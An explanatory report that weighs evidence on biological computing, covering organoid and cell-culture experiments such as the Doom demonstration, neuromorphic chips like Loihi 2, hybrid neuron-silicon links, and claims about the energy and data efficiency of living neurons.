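The differences are large in three of the four cases. But in the organoid version, the researchers added noise to the recorded spike counts after the tissue had responded, so the organoids could not have filtered it out. Redundancy is a more likely explanation. If activity from each part of a letter spreads across many electrodes in three organoids, losing half of the channels destroys less of the information. Software can also create redundancy, so the obvious control would be a fixed random mixture of the 32 settings.

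The experiment did not feed results back to the cells. Liu and colleagues say readers should treat it as a study of encoding and decoding "rather than as a direct test of organoid learning or long-term plasticity".

#### Two measures of what the tissue contributes

The Braille figures show why it is hard to attribute a hybrid system's performance to one of its parts. Silencing the tissue and leaving the rest of the system unchanged would reduce accuracy from 83 to about 4 percent, because a classifier that receives the same blank input every time must always name the same letter. By this measure, the organoids would appear to contribute 79 percentage points. Removing the tissue and retraining the software reduces accuracy only to 82 percent, which puts their contribution at one point.

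Both calculations are correct. Silencing the tissue shows whether the signal passes through it, while retraining the software without the tissue shows whether the system needs it. Performance can drop after silencing even if the tissue only relays the signal, so only the comparison with retrained software bears on whether living neurons offer a route to greater capability.

### The Doom demonstration

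In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game set in a three-dimensional maze. The independent researcher Sean Cole published the software and explained it in *doom-neuron*, a public code repository. The full system works in five steps:

1. An encoder, which includes a small image-processing network, takes in the screen and the distances to nearby walls.
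2. The encoder chooses which electrodes to stimulate, and the frequency, current and number of pulses.
3. The CL1 delivers the pulses, counts the spikes that follow, and sends the counts to another computer.
4. A decoder turns the counts into an action, such as moving, turning or shooting.
5. The game returns a reward, which the software uses to adjust the encoder and the decoder and to set the feedback pulses for the cells.

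The adjustment in the last step uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that makes small changes to a network's weights to favour actions that earned more reward than expected. PPO can change only digital weights, although DOOM Neuron's *PPO training*, a page of the project's documentation, describes it as a way to train biological neurons. If the cells learn, they do so in response to the feedback pulses. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026), an article in the trade publication R&D World, quotes a comment in Cole's code that the CL1 "performs NO computation". The comment describes how work is divided between the machines, with the game and the trained networks running elsewhere, and doesn't settle what the neurons do.

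The encoder is the main obstacle to crediting the cells with the system's performance. In the food-seeking task the encoder was a fixed formula, but in Doom it is a trained network, which can learn both the right move and the pulses that make the culture produce it. Cognitive Wonderland, in *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, notes that the encoder has eight stimulation channels to trigger seven actions, and compares the neurons to a bad game controller that doesn't always respond in the same way.

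Cole anticipates the objection and gives two replies. One is that learning stops when random numbers or zeros replace the spikes. The version in the video used a linear decoder with no bias term, so it scored each possible action as

a = W s,

where s is the list of spike counts and W the trained weights. This design does stop the decoder from playing alone. But if every entry in s is zero, every action scores zero whatever the weights are, and the agent's choices cannot depend on the game. Silence would prevent learning in such a system even if the cells were a passive relay.

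Cole also replies that rewards still improved in testing after the encoder's weights were frozen. This is better evidence because it rules out further learning by the encoder, the component most likely to explain the improvement. However, Cole gives no figures for the improvement, and the decoder can keep learning under the default settings. An improvement with both frozen would be much more direct evidence that the cells were responsible.

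Cole's notes also warn that an optional, more powerful decoder with an extra layer "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it may begin choosing actions itself instead of translating the culture's activity. Cole suggests that random spikes from the simulator may have caused the problem. The video used the simpler decoder, but press coverage applied the warning to the whole demonstration.

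#### The runs without cells

R&D World then ran Cole's code itself. *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) describes 451 episodes on a rented Nvidia H100 processor, using 15 random starting points, and 150 more on a laptop. The lowest possible score was −1,000, and Buntz counted any episode above −600 as a breakthrough. On the H100, 27 percent of episodes passed that mark with the signal intact, compared with 7 percent when noise replaced it and 8 percent when silence did. The agent killed no enemies in any condition and improved only by surviving longer.

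Buntz states that these runs used no living cells. He reasonably concludes that the decoder isn't a complete player that ignores its input, but it is unclear what the "intact signal" was without a culture to produce one. According to Cole's notes, the simulated spikes in the development software were random. If Buntz's runs used the same simulator, they compared two kinds of noise, and the 27 percent can't reflect any processing of the game by neurons, real or simulated. A simple difference in scale might explain the gap, because the noise setting in the project's code replaces whole-number spike counts with fractions between zero and one.

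The results also depended heavily on the starting point. Some runs improved quickly, and others stayed flat for all ten episodes in every condition. Episodes from the same starting point are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 15 per condition than to 150.

A decisive test would need a live culture and the following comparisons:

| Comparison | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
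| The same learning algorithm controls the game directly | Do the cells help or get in the way? |
| A fixed artificial network with similar responses replaces the cells | Does living tissue add anything beyond mixing signals? |
| Live cells play while the encoder and decoder stay frozen | Do the cells themselves improve? |
| As above, but with feedback unrelated to performance | Does the improvement depend on the results of play? |

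The experimenters would also have to use several cultures and many starting points, and report every run. Cognitive Wonderland suggests that the algorithm would probably play better if it controlled the game directly. That seems likely, since reinforcement learning has mastered far harder games without living neurons. The food-seeking study froze its encoder and decoder, but nobody has yet published a comparable result for a game as complex as Doom.

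### Neurons as a source of designs

The Biological Computing Company, a San Francisco start-up founded by two neurosurgeons, has made larger claims than any of these research groups. Its launch press release (The Biological Computing Co., 2026) calls it the first company to deploy a "neuron-based alternative to silicon AI". But the company "is not building a biological computer that replaces silicon", according to *Evolving How We Compute*, BASES's announcement of a talk by the company's chief executive, Alex Ksendzovsky. BASES is a Stanford student business association that organised the talk with the company.

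BASES describes cultures of 100,000 to 500,000 neurons that serve as a reservoir. The company encodes data as stimulation, records the responses, and uses them to build adapters, small pieces of software that fit inside an existing AI model. The neurons receive no training signal, and the finished adapters are purely digital. Yoshida interviewed the founders for *Brain-Derived Computing Zeros in on AI Software* and reports that the company's first product will be such software, and that its neuron chips "are not used for computing". Instead, the company studies how the neurons behave and codes algorithms that resemble this behavior into adapters. The neurons may therefore act as a reservoir in the laboratory, but the product does not use them when a customer generates a video.

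The claimed gains vary from one account to the next:

- Primary's *The Biological Computing Company raises $25M Seed*, from the company's lead investor, cites a 23-fold "retained improvement" in the efficiency of video models.
- An email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Living neurons integrated into modern AI processing, claims SF startup* says biological computing can process AI models five times faster than silicon chips alone.
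- Ksendzovsky told Yoshida that the adapters produced five to ten times more video, at higher quality.
- Earley Information Science's *Earley AI Podcast Ep 97* (2026) gives a 13 to 20 percent improvement in video quality and a four- to five-fold gain in efficiency.

These numbers don't necessarily contradict one another, because speed, efficiency, length and quality are different measures. But a multiple means little unless the reader knows the model, task and baseline. Tom's Hardware said at the launch that the company had revealed little of substance.

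The company has published technical results in four blog posts, which BASES summarises. One reports that images were easier to classify after being filtered through living networks. Another describes an adapter that improved image reconstruction by 27 percent in a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. A third reports that adding an adapter of about 156,000 parameters to a video generator keeps its videos coherent for longer. The last describes learning rules inspired by neurons, which did better than an established method for helping networks keep learning over 200 successive tasks.

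The image-reconstruction result has the most useful control, a comparison with random reservoirs that had the same number of parameters. The adapter beat them, which suggests that the recorded neurons supplied some structure that arbitrary mixing does not. A harder test would compare it with an adapter of the same size trained in the ordinary way without biological data. If the neuron-derived version still won, the company would have shown that neurons are a good source of design ideas.

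That finding would be valuable, but it would improve conventional AI without making a biological computer capable. The video model would still run on ordinary chips, and its developers could copy and test it like any other software. Ksendzovsky, the chief executive, ultimately aims to connect living neurons to data centres for real-time use. He expects this to take "probably five, 10 years", according to Upstarts Media's *Using Living Brain Cells To Train AI, With TBC's Alex Ksendzovsky*.

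## Neuromorphic chips and their connection to living cells

Most neuromorphic chips signal in spikes, as living neurons do, which makes them an obvious choice of electronics to connect to a neural culture. A few research groups have linked silicon neurons directly to cells. A combined system would have to outperform the chips alone, so their own capabilities are the first thing to assess.

### Events in place of clocked arithmetic

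Developers train and run most AI models on graphics processors (GPUs), which work through large tables of numbers in step with a clock. To compute one layer of a network, a GPU fetches the layer's weights from memory, multiplies the inputs by them and writes back the results. It usually does the full calculation even if many of the inputs are zero.

In a spiking chip, an input of zero produces no spike, so it triggers no work. Oliver Rhodes, who builds such systems at Manchester, told Scallan that keeping memory close to the processors restricts the algorithms engineers can use (*Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, 2026).

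Real chips follow the principle only in part. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip whose cores all wait for one another at the end of every time step. During learning, the chip reads every connection that is allowed to change, so updating one neuron takes as long as updating all of them.

Keeping memory beside the processing made a clearer difference. Loihi 2 performed more than six times as many operations per training example as a small Nvidia GPU running a version of the same method, yet finished in about a quarter of the time. The GPU spent most of its time on the fixed overhead of launching each small job. This overhead matters much less when a GPU handles many examples at once, as in ordinary training.

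#### One neuron, step by step

The main neuron in this experiment is simple enough to work through by hand. It stores a pattern as a list of weights. When an input arrives, the neuron multiplies each value by the matching weight and adds the products to get a score, y, for how well the input fits the pattern. Its voltage, v, starts from that score and rises by a fixed amount, β, at each time step t:

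v(t) = y + βt.

The neuron spikes when v reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, β is 0.15 and the input is (0.6, 0.8). Neuron A has weights (1, 0), so its score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Neuron B stores a pattern that matches the input less well and scores 0.35.

| Time step | Voltage of A | Voltage of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.05 (spike) | 0.80 |

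A's spike resets both voltages to zero, so B never reaches the threshold. Without the reset, B would have crossed it at step 5. The network thus selects the better match without gathering the scores in one place to compare them. Many other spiking models add a leak, which makes the voltage decay between inputs.

The neuron can then learn from the result. Backpropagation sends error signals back through every layer of a network. A local learning rule uses only quantities available at the connection itself, plus a signal, r, which is +1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The rule of Hajizada and colleagues changes the winning neuron's weights by

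Δw = α(r x − w y),

where x is the input on that connection, w the current weight and α the learning rate. If A was right and α is 0.2, its first weight changes by 0.2 × (0.6 − 1 × 0.6) = 0 and its second by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0 × 0.6) = 0.16. With weights of (1, 0.16), A scores 0.728 on the same input and spikes at step 2 instead of step 3.

### The largest systems

Intel's biggest neuromorphic machine, Hala Point, went to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024. Intel says it holds 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. A machine in Dresden with 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips went into operation in April 2025, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). Zhejiang University in China unveiled Darwin Monkey that August. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports that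 it has more than 100 billion synapses.

| System | Chips | Neurons it can simulate |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNcloud, Dresden | 35,000 SpiNNaker2 | up to 5 billion |
| Darwin Monkey, Zhejiang | 960 Darwin 3 | over 2 billion |
| Hala Point, Sandia | 1,152 Loihi 2 | up to 1.15 billion |
| Braunfels, Sandia | 1,152 SpiNNaker2 | about 175 million |

The Dresden neuron count comes from *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (NEST Conference, 2025), and the Braunfels figures come from *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (The Next Platform).

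These counts are best read as upper limits. *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026) gives SpiNNaker2 a range of 250 to 1,000 neurons per processing element, depending on how densely the neurons connect. The Braunfels figure works out to 1,000 neurons for each of its roughly 175,000 cores, the top of that range, so a densely connected network would have to be much smaller.

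Simulating a brain can take many more neuromorphic chips than their listed capacity suggests. To simulate a fruit fly brain, researchers spread its wiring diagram of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses over 12 Loihi 2 chips, according to *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026). One chip should have been enough based on the capacity listed in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), which is up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses per Loihi 2.

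Brain simulation is one of the main uses of these machines. Owens reports in *Sandia Lab News* that Sandia's researchers have also used neuromorphic methods to calculate how heat flows through an object, by simulating many random walks. According to TechBriefly (2025), Zhejiang University says that Darwin Monkey has handled content generation, logical reasoning and mathematics, but this list of task types doesn't show how hard the problems were.

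Speed records can also mislead, because a large speed-up on a specialised calculation implies little about general AI. In July 2026 a team led from Peking University presented a chip that stores data and computes in the same memory array. In *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, Chik (2026) reports that the chip is used for one such calculation, modelling complex brain structures in real time.

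Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new chip architecture, "possibly neuromorphic", according to *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026).

### Running a network or learning on the chip

Some brain-inspired chips, most clearly IBM's NorthPole, run ordinary neural networks trained elsewhere. NorthPole borrows the brain's placement of memory beside processing, but it computes with ordinary numbers rather than spikes. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that ran three copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model at once. The rack could instead hold one 70-billion-parameter model. The weights stay fixed while the model runs. Apart from small effects of lower numerical precision, the model is the same one that would run on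 a GPU.

Loihi 2 can also run a language model, though so far a much smaller one. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted an existing model with 370 million parameters. Each weight in its main layers is zero or a fixed positive or negative value, so the chip can replace most multiplications with additions. They put one block of the model on a chip and estimated the speed of the whole model. Rounding the numbers to suit Loihi 2 did not reduce accuracy in tests on a GPU.

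The model was weak, averaging about 40 percent on six language tests, compared with 51 percent for a conventional model with 500 million parameters. Abreu and colleagues attributed much of that gap to the conventional model's better training. The chip may run a model faster or on less power, but it does not make the model more capable.

Learning on the chip departs further from familiar AI, because the weights change during use. Hajizada and colleagues tested Loihi 2 on recognising 40 kinds of object from video, showing it each frame once and in order. The system was right 55 percent of the time after one short clip of each object, and 90 percent after 25 clips of each. A conventional method that stores old examples and rehearses them scored 91 percent, and the best conventional method scored 96 percent.

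The system also kept most of what it had learned. By the end of the one-clip test, its accuracy on each object had fallen an average of 13 percentage points from its peak. An ordinary network that kept training on each new object lost 65 points.

But the chip learns only the final step, which turns 1,280 numbers into a label. A conventional vision network, trained in advance and then frozen, produces those numbers from each frame. The chip's learning rule is also simpler than the one in the worked example above. The chip copies a new pattern into an unused neuron once and never adjusts it. When it makes a mistake, it recruits another neuron. The rule that adjusts patterns gradually runs only in simulation.

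The design has room for 300 stored patterns. Each pattern neuron must be able to silence all the others, so the number of connections grows with the square of the number of neurons, from 90,000 for 300 neurons to 9 million for 3,000. Hajizada and colleagues propose routing the signals through a central neuron to avoid this. For now, the machines with billions of neurons and the chips that learn are separate achievements, so the size of those machines does not measure progress on chips that learn.

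The distinction also matters for regulation. Engineers rate spiking chips in synaptic operations per second (*Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions*, 2026). *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* argues that rules based on FLOP counts therefore miss these chips, and that their changing weights make them hard to audit. Both points apply only weakly to NorthPole, because its models are first trained conventionally.

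### Linking silicon neurons to living ones

A biological computer such as the CL1 already records each spike as an electrode number and a time. A spiking chip takes its input in nearly the same form, so a direct link can leave out much of the usual encoding and decoding:

1. An electrode picks up a spike from a living neuron.
2. An artificial synapse scales the signal according to the strength of the connection.
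3. A silicon neuron adds the scaled signal to its voltage.
4. When the silicon neuron reaches its threshold, its spike passes through another artificial synapse and triggers a pulse at an electrode beside a living cell.

*Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* (Barros, López Bernal and Scherer, 2026) cites delays of under 10 milliseconds in existing systems between a recorded spike and the stimulation that follows. A link that uses individual spikes could therefore be much faster than the food-seeking system, which took seconds to make each move. However, living and silicon neurons rarely match one to one, because an electrode can pick up signals from several cells and a pulse can excite many.

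The artificial synapse is often a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it and persists when the power is off. It can therefore store a connection's strength and apply it in the same place. The circuit multiplies and adds physically, because the current through each memristor equals the voltage across it times its conductance, and currents that meet at a wire add up. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of summation as taking effectively no extra resources. Artificial synapses are attractive for hybrid systems because experimenters can set and measure their strength, which they cannot do for the synapses inside a cell culture.

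*Memristive synapses connect brain and silicon spiking neurons* (Serb, Corna and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that connected one living rat neuron in Padua to two silicon neurons in Zurich. The connections ran over the internet through memristors in Southampton, which grew stronger or weaker depending on how fast the neurons on either side fired, much as many living synapses do.

Another experiment that year used chemical signals instead of electrical spikes. In *A biohybrid synapse with neurotransmitter-mediated plasticity*, Keene, Lubrano and colleagues grew dopamine-releasing cells on an organic electronic device, and the dopamine caused a lasting change in the device's conductance. Both experiments showed that a signal can pass between cells and electronics and leave a lasting change in the electronics. Neither gave the combined system a task comparable to Pong or pole-balancing.

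### Whether joining them removes a limit

Barros and colleagues would count a system as truly hybrid only if the cells and the AI change each other and both adapt through the exchange. The food-seeking system fails this test because its encoder and decoder stayed fixed. The Doom system might pass, but only if someone shows that its cells learned. As an example of a useful division of labour, Barros and colleagues imagine a robot in which a cell culture responds to fast-changing touch and motion signals while software keeps the map and plans the route. They write that whether such a pairing can do anything its parts cannot "remains a hypothesis to be tested".

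A neuromorphic chip connected to living cells would most plausibly help by correcting for drift. Kim and colleagues' light-sensitive cultures became much less accurate after about two hours because the cells changed while the trained readout stayed the same. A small learning chip beside the culture could keep adjusting the readout. An ordinary processor could do that too, so the neuromorphic chip might make the system smaller or more efficient without making it more capable.

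Artificial synapses would keep their settings after the cells died, but so would a trained digital readout. Both sets of settings are fitted to one cell culture and would help with a new culture only if it behaved similarly.

Joining a neuromorphic chip to living cells does not widen the connection between them. If each of the CL1's 60 usable electrodes carried a separate yes-or-no signal every millisecond, the culture could send at most 60,000 bits per second to the chip. By Intel's figures, the chips inside Hala Point can exchange 5 terabytes per second, more than 600 million times as much. A faster or larger chip would be idle most of the time because data from the cells would arrive so slowly.

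It is also unclear what the cells would add. Researchers most often hope they would help a system learn quickly from few examples, but Loihi 2 already does this to some extent without living tissue. As with Doom, the cells would be shown to help only if the hybrid system outperformed both the chip alone and the chip with a small artificial network in place of the culture.

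## Claims about energy and data efficiency

Even if living cells add little to what a hybrid system can do, they might be worth using if they needed less energy than silicon. According to the website Live in the Future, press coverage of the field keeps repeating the figure "1 million times more energy-efficient than silicon". The promised energy savings affect whether anyone will build biological computers at scale, because few investors would pay for slow, short-lived hardware that also used more electricity.

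The promise usually combines four separate claims:

1. The human brain is efficient.
2. A neuron in a dish is efficient.
3. A whole biological computer, including its pumps and electronics, is efficient.
4. A biological computer does more useful work per joule than the alternatives. (A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second.)

Biocomputers would save electricity only if they used less energy to do the same useful work, but most of the evidence people cite is about the brain. Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, writes that biocomputers are "still more efficient than any supercomputer" and cites a study of rat brains, which suggests that the brain uses "30 watts of power a day". The "a day" is a mistake, since a watt is already a rate, and the figure describes a brain rather than a biocomputer. In the introduction to their Braille study, Liu and colleagues similarly go from the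 brain's 20 watts to organoids that learn "while consuming orders of magnitude less energy".

### The brain and the single cell

Talavera and Ulmann estimate that the brain does 1,000 to 1,000,000 times more computation per watt than Frontier, an American supercomputer that draws 24.6 megawatts. The range is wide because published estimates of the brain's computing rate differ by a factor of a thousand.

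A comparison of energy alone avoids that problem. A brain that uses 20 watts for 20 years consumes about 3.5 megawatt-hours. *Life-cycle assessment of biohybrid neural computing systems* (Anzà, Anzà and Magliaro, 2026) cites an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training the language model GPT-3. One trained model can serve millions of people, so the comparison understates the software's efficiency, but 3.5 megawatt-hours is still very little for everything a person learns in 20 years.

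A neuron in a dish probably uses about as much energy as a neuron in a brain, since the chemistry is the same, but that doesn't mean it does as much useful work with that energy. The brain can do so much on 20 watts because of how its cells are organised, and a culture has little of that organisation. Cultured neurons also use energy on spontaneous spikes unrelated to the task.

### What a whole unit draws

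Cortical Labs puts the power of a CL1 at about 25 watts, according to Stan (2026) in *A data centre rack running on living neurons*, while Information Age gives 30 watts. Sources also disagree about the number of neurons, with counts from 200,000 to 800,000. Dividing power by neurons gives:

| | Power | Neurons | Power per neuron | Multiple of the brain's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 W | 86 billion | 0.00023 microwatts | 1 |
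| CL1, most favourable figures | 25 W | 800,000 | 31 microwatts | about 130,000 |
| CL1, least favourable figures | 30 W | 200,000 | 150 microwatts | about 650,000 |

Zhou and colleagues measured the power directly. They collected 96,186 readings from 67 CL1 units over two days of typical use:

| Percentile of readings | 1st | 10th | 50th | 90th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (W) | 10.6 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 25.5 |

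These readings are for whole units, and Zhou and colleagues do not divide them between life support and electronics. If each neuron uses as much power as one in a brain, 800,000 neurons need about 0.2 milliwatts, less than 0.001 percent of the median reading. Even if neurons in a dish used ten times as much, the equipment around them would account for more than 99.99 percent of the total.

In principle, many cultures could share that equipment, since one incubator can warm hundreds of dishes and one pump can feed several chips. But to match the brain's power per neuron, a 25-watt machine would have to support about 107 billion neurons, more than a human brain contains. The racks built so far don't show that sharing lowers the power per unit. Stan reports that the Singapore prototype holds 20 units and that a full rack draws 800 to 1,000 watts. Twenty units at 25 watts would use only 500 watts,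 so a full rack must hold more units or also power other equipment.

The power used by electronics may be harder to share among organoids than the power used to keep them warm. Anzà and colleagues cite an estimate, extrapolated from data on cultivated meat, that an organoid with its life support uses about 75 watts per kilogram of tissue, roughly five times as much as a brain. Adding a high-density electrode array and the circuits that process its signals raises the figure to about one million watts per kilogram. By this estimate, better incubators could save only a tiny part of the total, because almost all the power goes to communicating with the cells.

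The estimate comes from *To brain or not to brain organoids* (Magliaro and Ahluwalia, 2023), which warns that organoid computing might need more power than the most powerful computers. But scaling the estimate up to a brain's weight of organoids, about 1.4 kilograms, gives only 1.4 megawatts, about a seventeenth of the Frontier supercomputer's power. Extrapolating from tiny pieces of tissue to a whole brain is also very uncertain, since nobody would build the larger machine by copying today's electronics thousands of times over.

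Power per neuron is a poor target because engineers could improve it without making the machine more useful. Growing ten times as many cells on the same 60 electrodes would cut the figure by about 90 percent but add no channels between the cells and the computer.

### Costs that the power reading leaves out

A CL1's power reading excludes the months it takes to grow the culture. In the food-seeking study, Zhou and colleagues turned stem cells into young neurons over 30 to 40 days and froze them. They then thawed the neurons onto the chips and let them mature for another 60 days at body temperature, replacing half of the growth medium three times a week.

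The medium contains growth factors, proteins that help neurons survive and mature. Researchers use only tiny quantities, but manufacturers make these proteins in mammalian cell cultures, to pharmaceutical purity standards. Anzà and colleagues point out that environmental assessments commonly ignore ingredients that make up less than one percent of a product's mass. This would exclude some of the inputs with the largest environmental impacts, including the growth factors and the rare metals in some electrodes. They also want assessments to count the incineration of used medium and dead tissue, and the conventional computers that interpret the cells' signals.

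People do much of the work of keeping the cultures alive. In the food-seeking study, someone changed the medium by hand every day for 17 of the 26 cultures, and a pump changed it for the other nine. Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive of Cortical Labs, told Information Age that keeping cells alive is often "laborious and time-consuming", and the company has to replace each unit's tubing every five to six months. Tanveer (2024), in *Starting a Synthetic Biological Intelligence Lab from Scratch*, warns newcomers about risks that could cause substantial delays or extra costs.

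Growing cells can also cost far less than buying a complete machine. Talavera and Ulmann cite costs as low as €0.36 to grow an organoid of about 100,000 cells and €0.66 to maintain it for a year. A complete CL1 costs $35,000. They note that researchers have not agreed on what a mature system would cost, and that some expect the cost to rise as systems become more complex.

#### Sharing out the cost of waiting

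A graphics processor uses much less power when idle, and its owner can switch it off, but a culture needs warmth and nutrients all the time. At the median reading, a CL1 uses about 100 kilowatt-hours in six months whether or not anyone gives it a task.

Because the machine draws power constantly, the energy used per result depends on how much of the time it is in use. A move in the food-seeking task takes 6 to 12 seconds, so at 22.7 watts it uses 136 to 272 joules. If the task runs for only one hour a day and the whole day's energy is divided among the moves, each move uses 3,300 to 6,500 joules. Anzà and colleagues recommend that any assessment state how it allocates this constant energy use and test how much a different choice would change the figure.

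### Comparisons with graphics processors

Chong told Information Age that a CL1 uses "far less" power than the graphics processors in AI data centres, which he said can each draw thousands of watts. Live in the Future lists a lower figure, 700 watts, for Nvidia's H100. Zhou and colleagues cite 579 to 641 watts for a typical workstation with a graphics processor. A CL1 draws less than any of these. According to Stan, a full rack of CL1s uses one kilowatt or less, while an ordinary server rack uses several kilowatts and a dense AI rack can use more than a hundred.

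But these figures measure only the power each machine draws, not how much it can do with that power. An H100 can run large language models, while the best cultures on the food-seeking task chose the right one of three moves about half the time. Stan points out that the Singapore partners' announcement presented biological computing as a way to expand AI with far less power but gave no energy figures.

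Some comparisons understate the cells' capabilities. Live in the Future calculates that a CL1 has 400,000 times fewer "processing elements" than an H100, but this counts each neuron as equal to one transistor. A transistor in a digital chip is a simple switch, while a neuron combines signals from many others and changes its connections over time.

Operations per watt isn't a usable measure either, because nobody knows how to count a culture's operations. Zhou and colleagues offer their power readings only as a starting point for later comparisons. Anzà and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed life-cycle assessment (an account of environmental impact from manufacture to disposal) of a complete system. Researchers have not agreed on what unit of useful output such an assessment should use.

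#### A closer rival

Anzà and colleagues suggest that neuromorphic chips may be the most honest comparison, since engineers design them for the same kind of small, spike-based task. They cite 23.6 trillionths of a joule for each synaptic operation on Intel's first Loihi chip. (A synaptic operation is the processing of one spike at one connection.)

If a culture of 800,000 neurons has 1,000 connections per neuron (about the brain's average by Talavera and Ulmann's figures) and each neuron spikes once a second, it produces 800 million synaptic events per second. At Loihi's energy use per event, handling them would take about 0.02 watts, roughly a thousandth of what a CL1 draws. This leaves out the chip's standby power and the computer that controls it, and a living synapse may do more than an artificial one, but the chip still has a large advantage.

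#### One task that allows a rough test

The food-seeking study allows a direct energy estimate because a small artificial network learned the same task. The cultures' 150 moves take 23 to 38 minutes, including the rests between episodes, and a CL1 running at the median power would use 31,000 to 52,000 joules in that time.

The artificial network needed at least 600 moves to reach the same score. Zhou and colleagues do not report its energy use, but the network was so small that almost any computer could run it quickly. A laptop drawing 50 watts and making only 100 moves a second would finish in six seconds and use 300 joules, less than a hundredth of what the CL1 would use. A 600-watt workstation at the same speed would use about a tenth as much as the CL1.

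The search for good settings probably widened the gap in energy use. The cultures' 4,000 hours of play would have used about 91 kilowatt-hours. At the laptop's assumed speed, running each of the software's 9,500 configurations once for 150 moves would take four hours and use 0.2 kilowatt-hours.

The CL1 is least efficient on tiny tasks because its life support uses almost the same energy however little the cells do. A future machine could spread that energy over much more work. But this tiny task is the closest thing to a common task that anyone has published, and the living system appears to be far less energy-efficient on it. The evidence so far does not support the claim about useful work per joule.

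### Learning from fewer examples

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, describes how much practice a system needs to reach a given level of performance. The evidence that cells are data-efficient is stronger than the evidence that they are energy-efficient. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared DishBrain, the Pong-playing system, with three established reinforcement-learning algorithms. Most of the team worked at Cortical Labs.

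A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so each algorithm got 70 rallies of practice. The team trained 150 networks with each algorithm and compared them with 174 sessions of human cells and 110 of mouse cells. They tried three kinds of input for the software: an image of the game, four numbers giving the positions of the ball and paddle, and a simplified signal for the ball alone.

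With each of the three inputs, the cultures averaged longer rallies than every algorithm in the last 15 minutes. Only the cultures' rallies grew significantly longer during a session. When trained on tens of thousands of rallies, all three image-based algorithms eventually overtook the cultures.

#### How strong the comparison is

The cultures beat software that had barely begun to learn, and their own play was very modest. By Cognitive Wonderland's reading of the original Pong results, they improved from 0.7–0.9 hits per rally to 1.0–1.1. The cells' advantage mostly disappeared on long rallies. With the ball-only input, the A2C algorithm did significantly better than the human cells in the last 15 minutes.

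The inputs are a more serious problem. The cells received the ball's position relative to the paddle. As Cognitive Wonderland notes, this reduces the game to a trivial rule: if the ball is above, move up, and if it is below, move down. None of the three software versions received that signal directly:

- The image version had to learn to find the ball and paddle in a grid of 1,600 pixels.
- The four-number version received the change in each number since the previous frame. This shows how the ball and paddle are moving, but not where they are.
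- The ball-only version received the ball's height and distance without the position of the paddle, so it could not reliably tell which way to move.

If the code matches the published description, the software had a harder task than the cells in every version. A fairer test would give a simple program the same relative position the cells received. Eight electrodes and five pulse rates make 40 combinations, so the program could store what it learned in a 40-row table and might need very little practice.

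Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a limited range of settings for the algorithms. They also left out model-based reinforcement learning, in which software learns to predict the effects of its actions and so typically needs less practice. They did test a different program based on active inference, a theory of learning related to the free energy principle. It learned faster than the standard algorithms, so fast learning from little data is possible without living cells.

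The Pong study shows that a culture can improve within about 70 rallies while some standard algorithms, set up in a particular way, do not. As in the food-seeking study, the cells' advantage is over the particular programs tested, and the best software for the task might need less data than the cells.

A saving in data can also be presented as a saving in time. Talavera and Ulmann cite an experiment in which organoids needed four training epochs to predict a chaotic system about as well as an artificial network that had trained for 50. They describe this as a reduction of more than 90 percent in training time. But an epoch is one pass through the training data, and each pass may take an organoid much longer.

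### Why few steps can still be slow

The time a system needs to learn is the number of steps multiplied by the time each step takes:

T = N × t.

Data efficiency lowers the number of trials, N, but the time per trial, t, is long for living cells and can't be reduced very far, because neurons need time to respond and experimenters need time to deliver feedback. In the food-seeking example, the cultures needed a quarter as many moves as the software but took at least 200 times as long, even compared with a laptop running only 100 moves a second.

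The Pong cultures reacted much faster, with a delay of about five milliseconds between a spike and the next stimulation, but they still had to play in real time. Each rally took about 17 seconds, including the pauses after misses. At that speed, an algorithm that needed 20,000 rallies would take about four days, while a simulation running a thousand times faster would finish in under six minutes. Cognitive Wonderland gives the more extreme example of the software that beat world champions at the strategy game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of hundreds of years.

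More capable living systems could take far longer to train. Thomas Hartung, a founder of organoid intelligence, told Spichak that a biocomputer that learns might need several years of training, as a person does, and that this would limit its uses.

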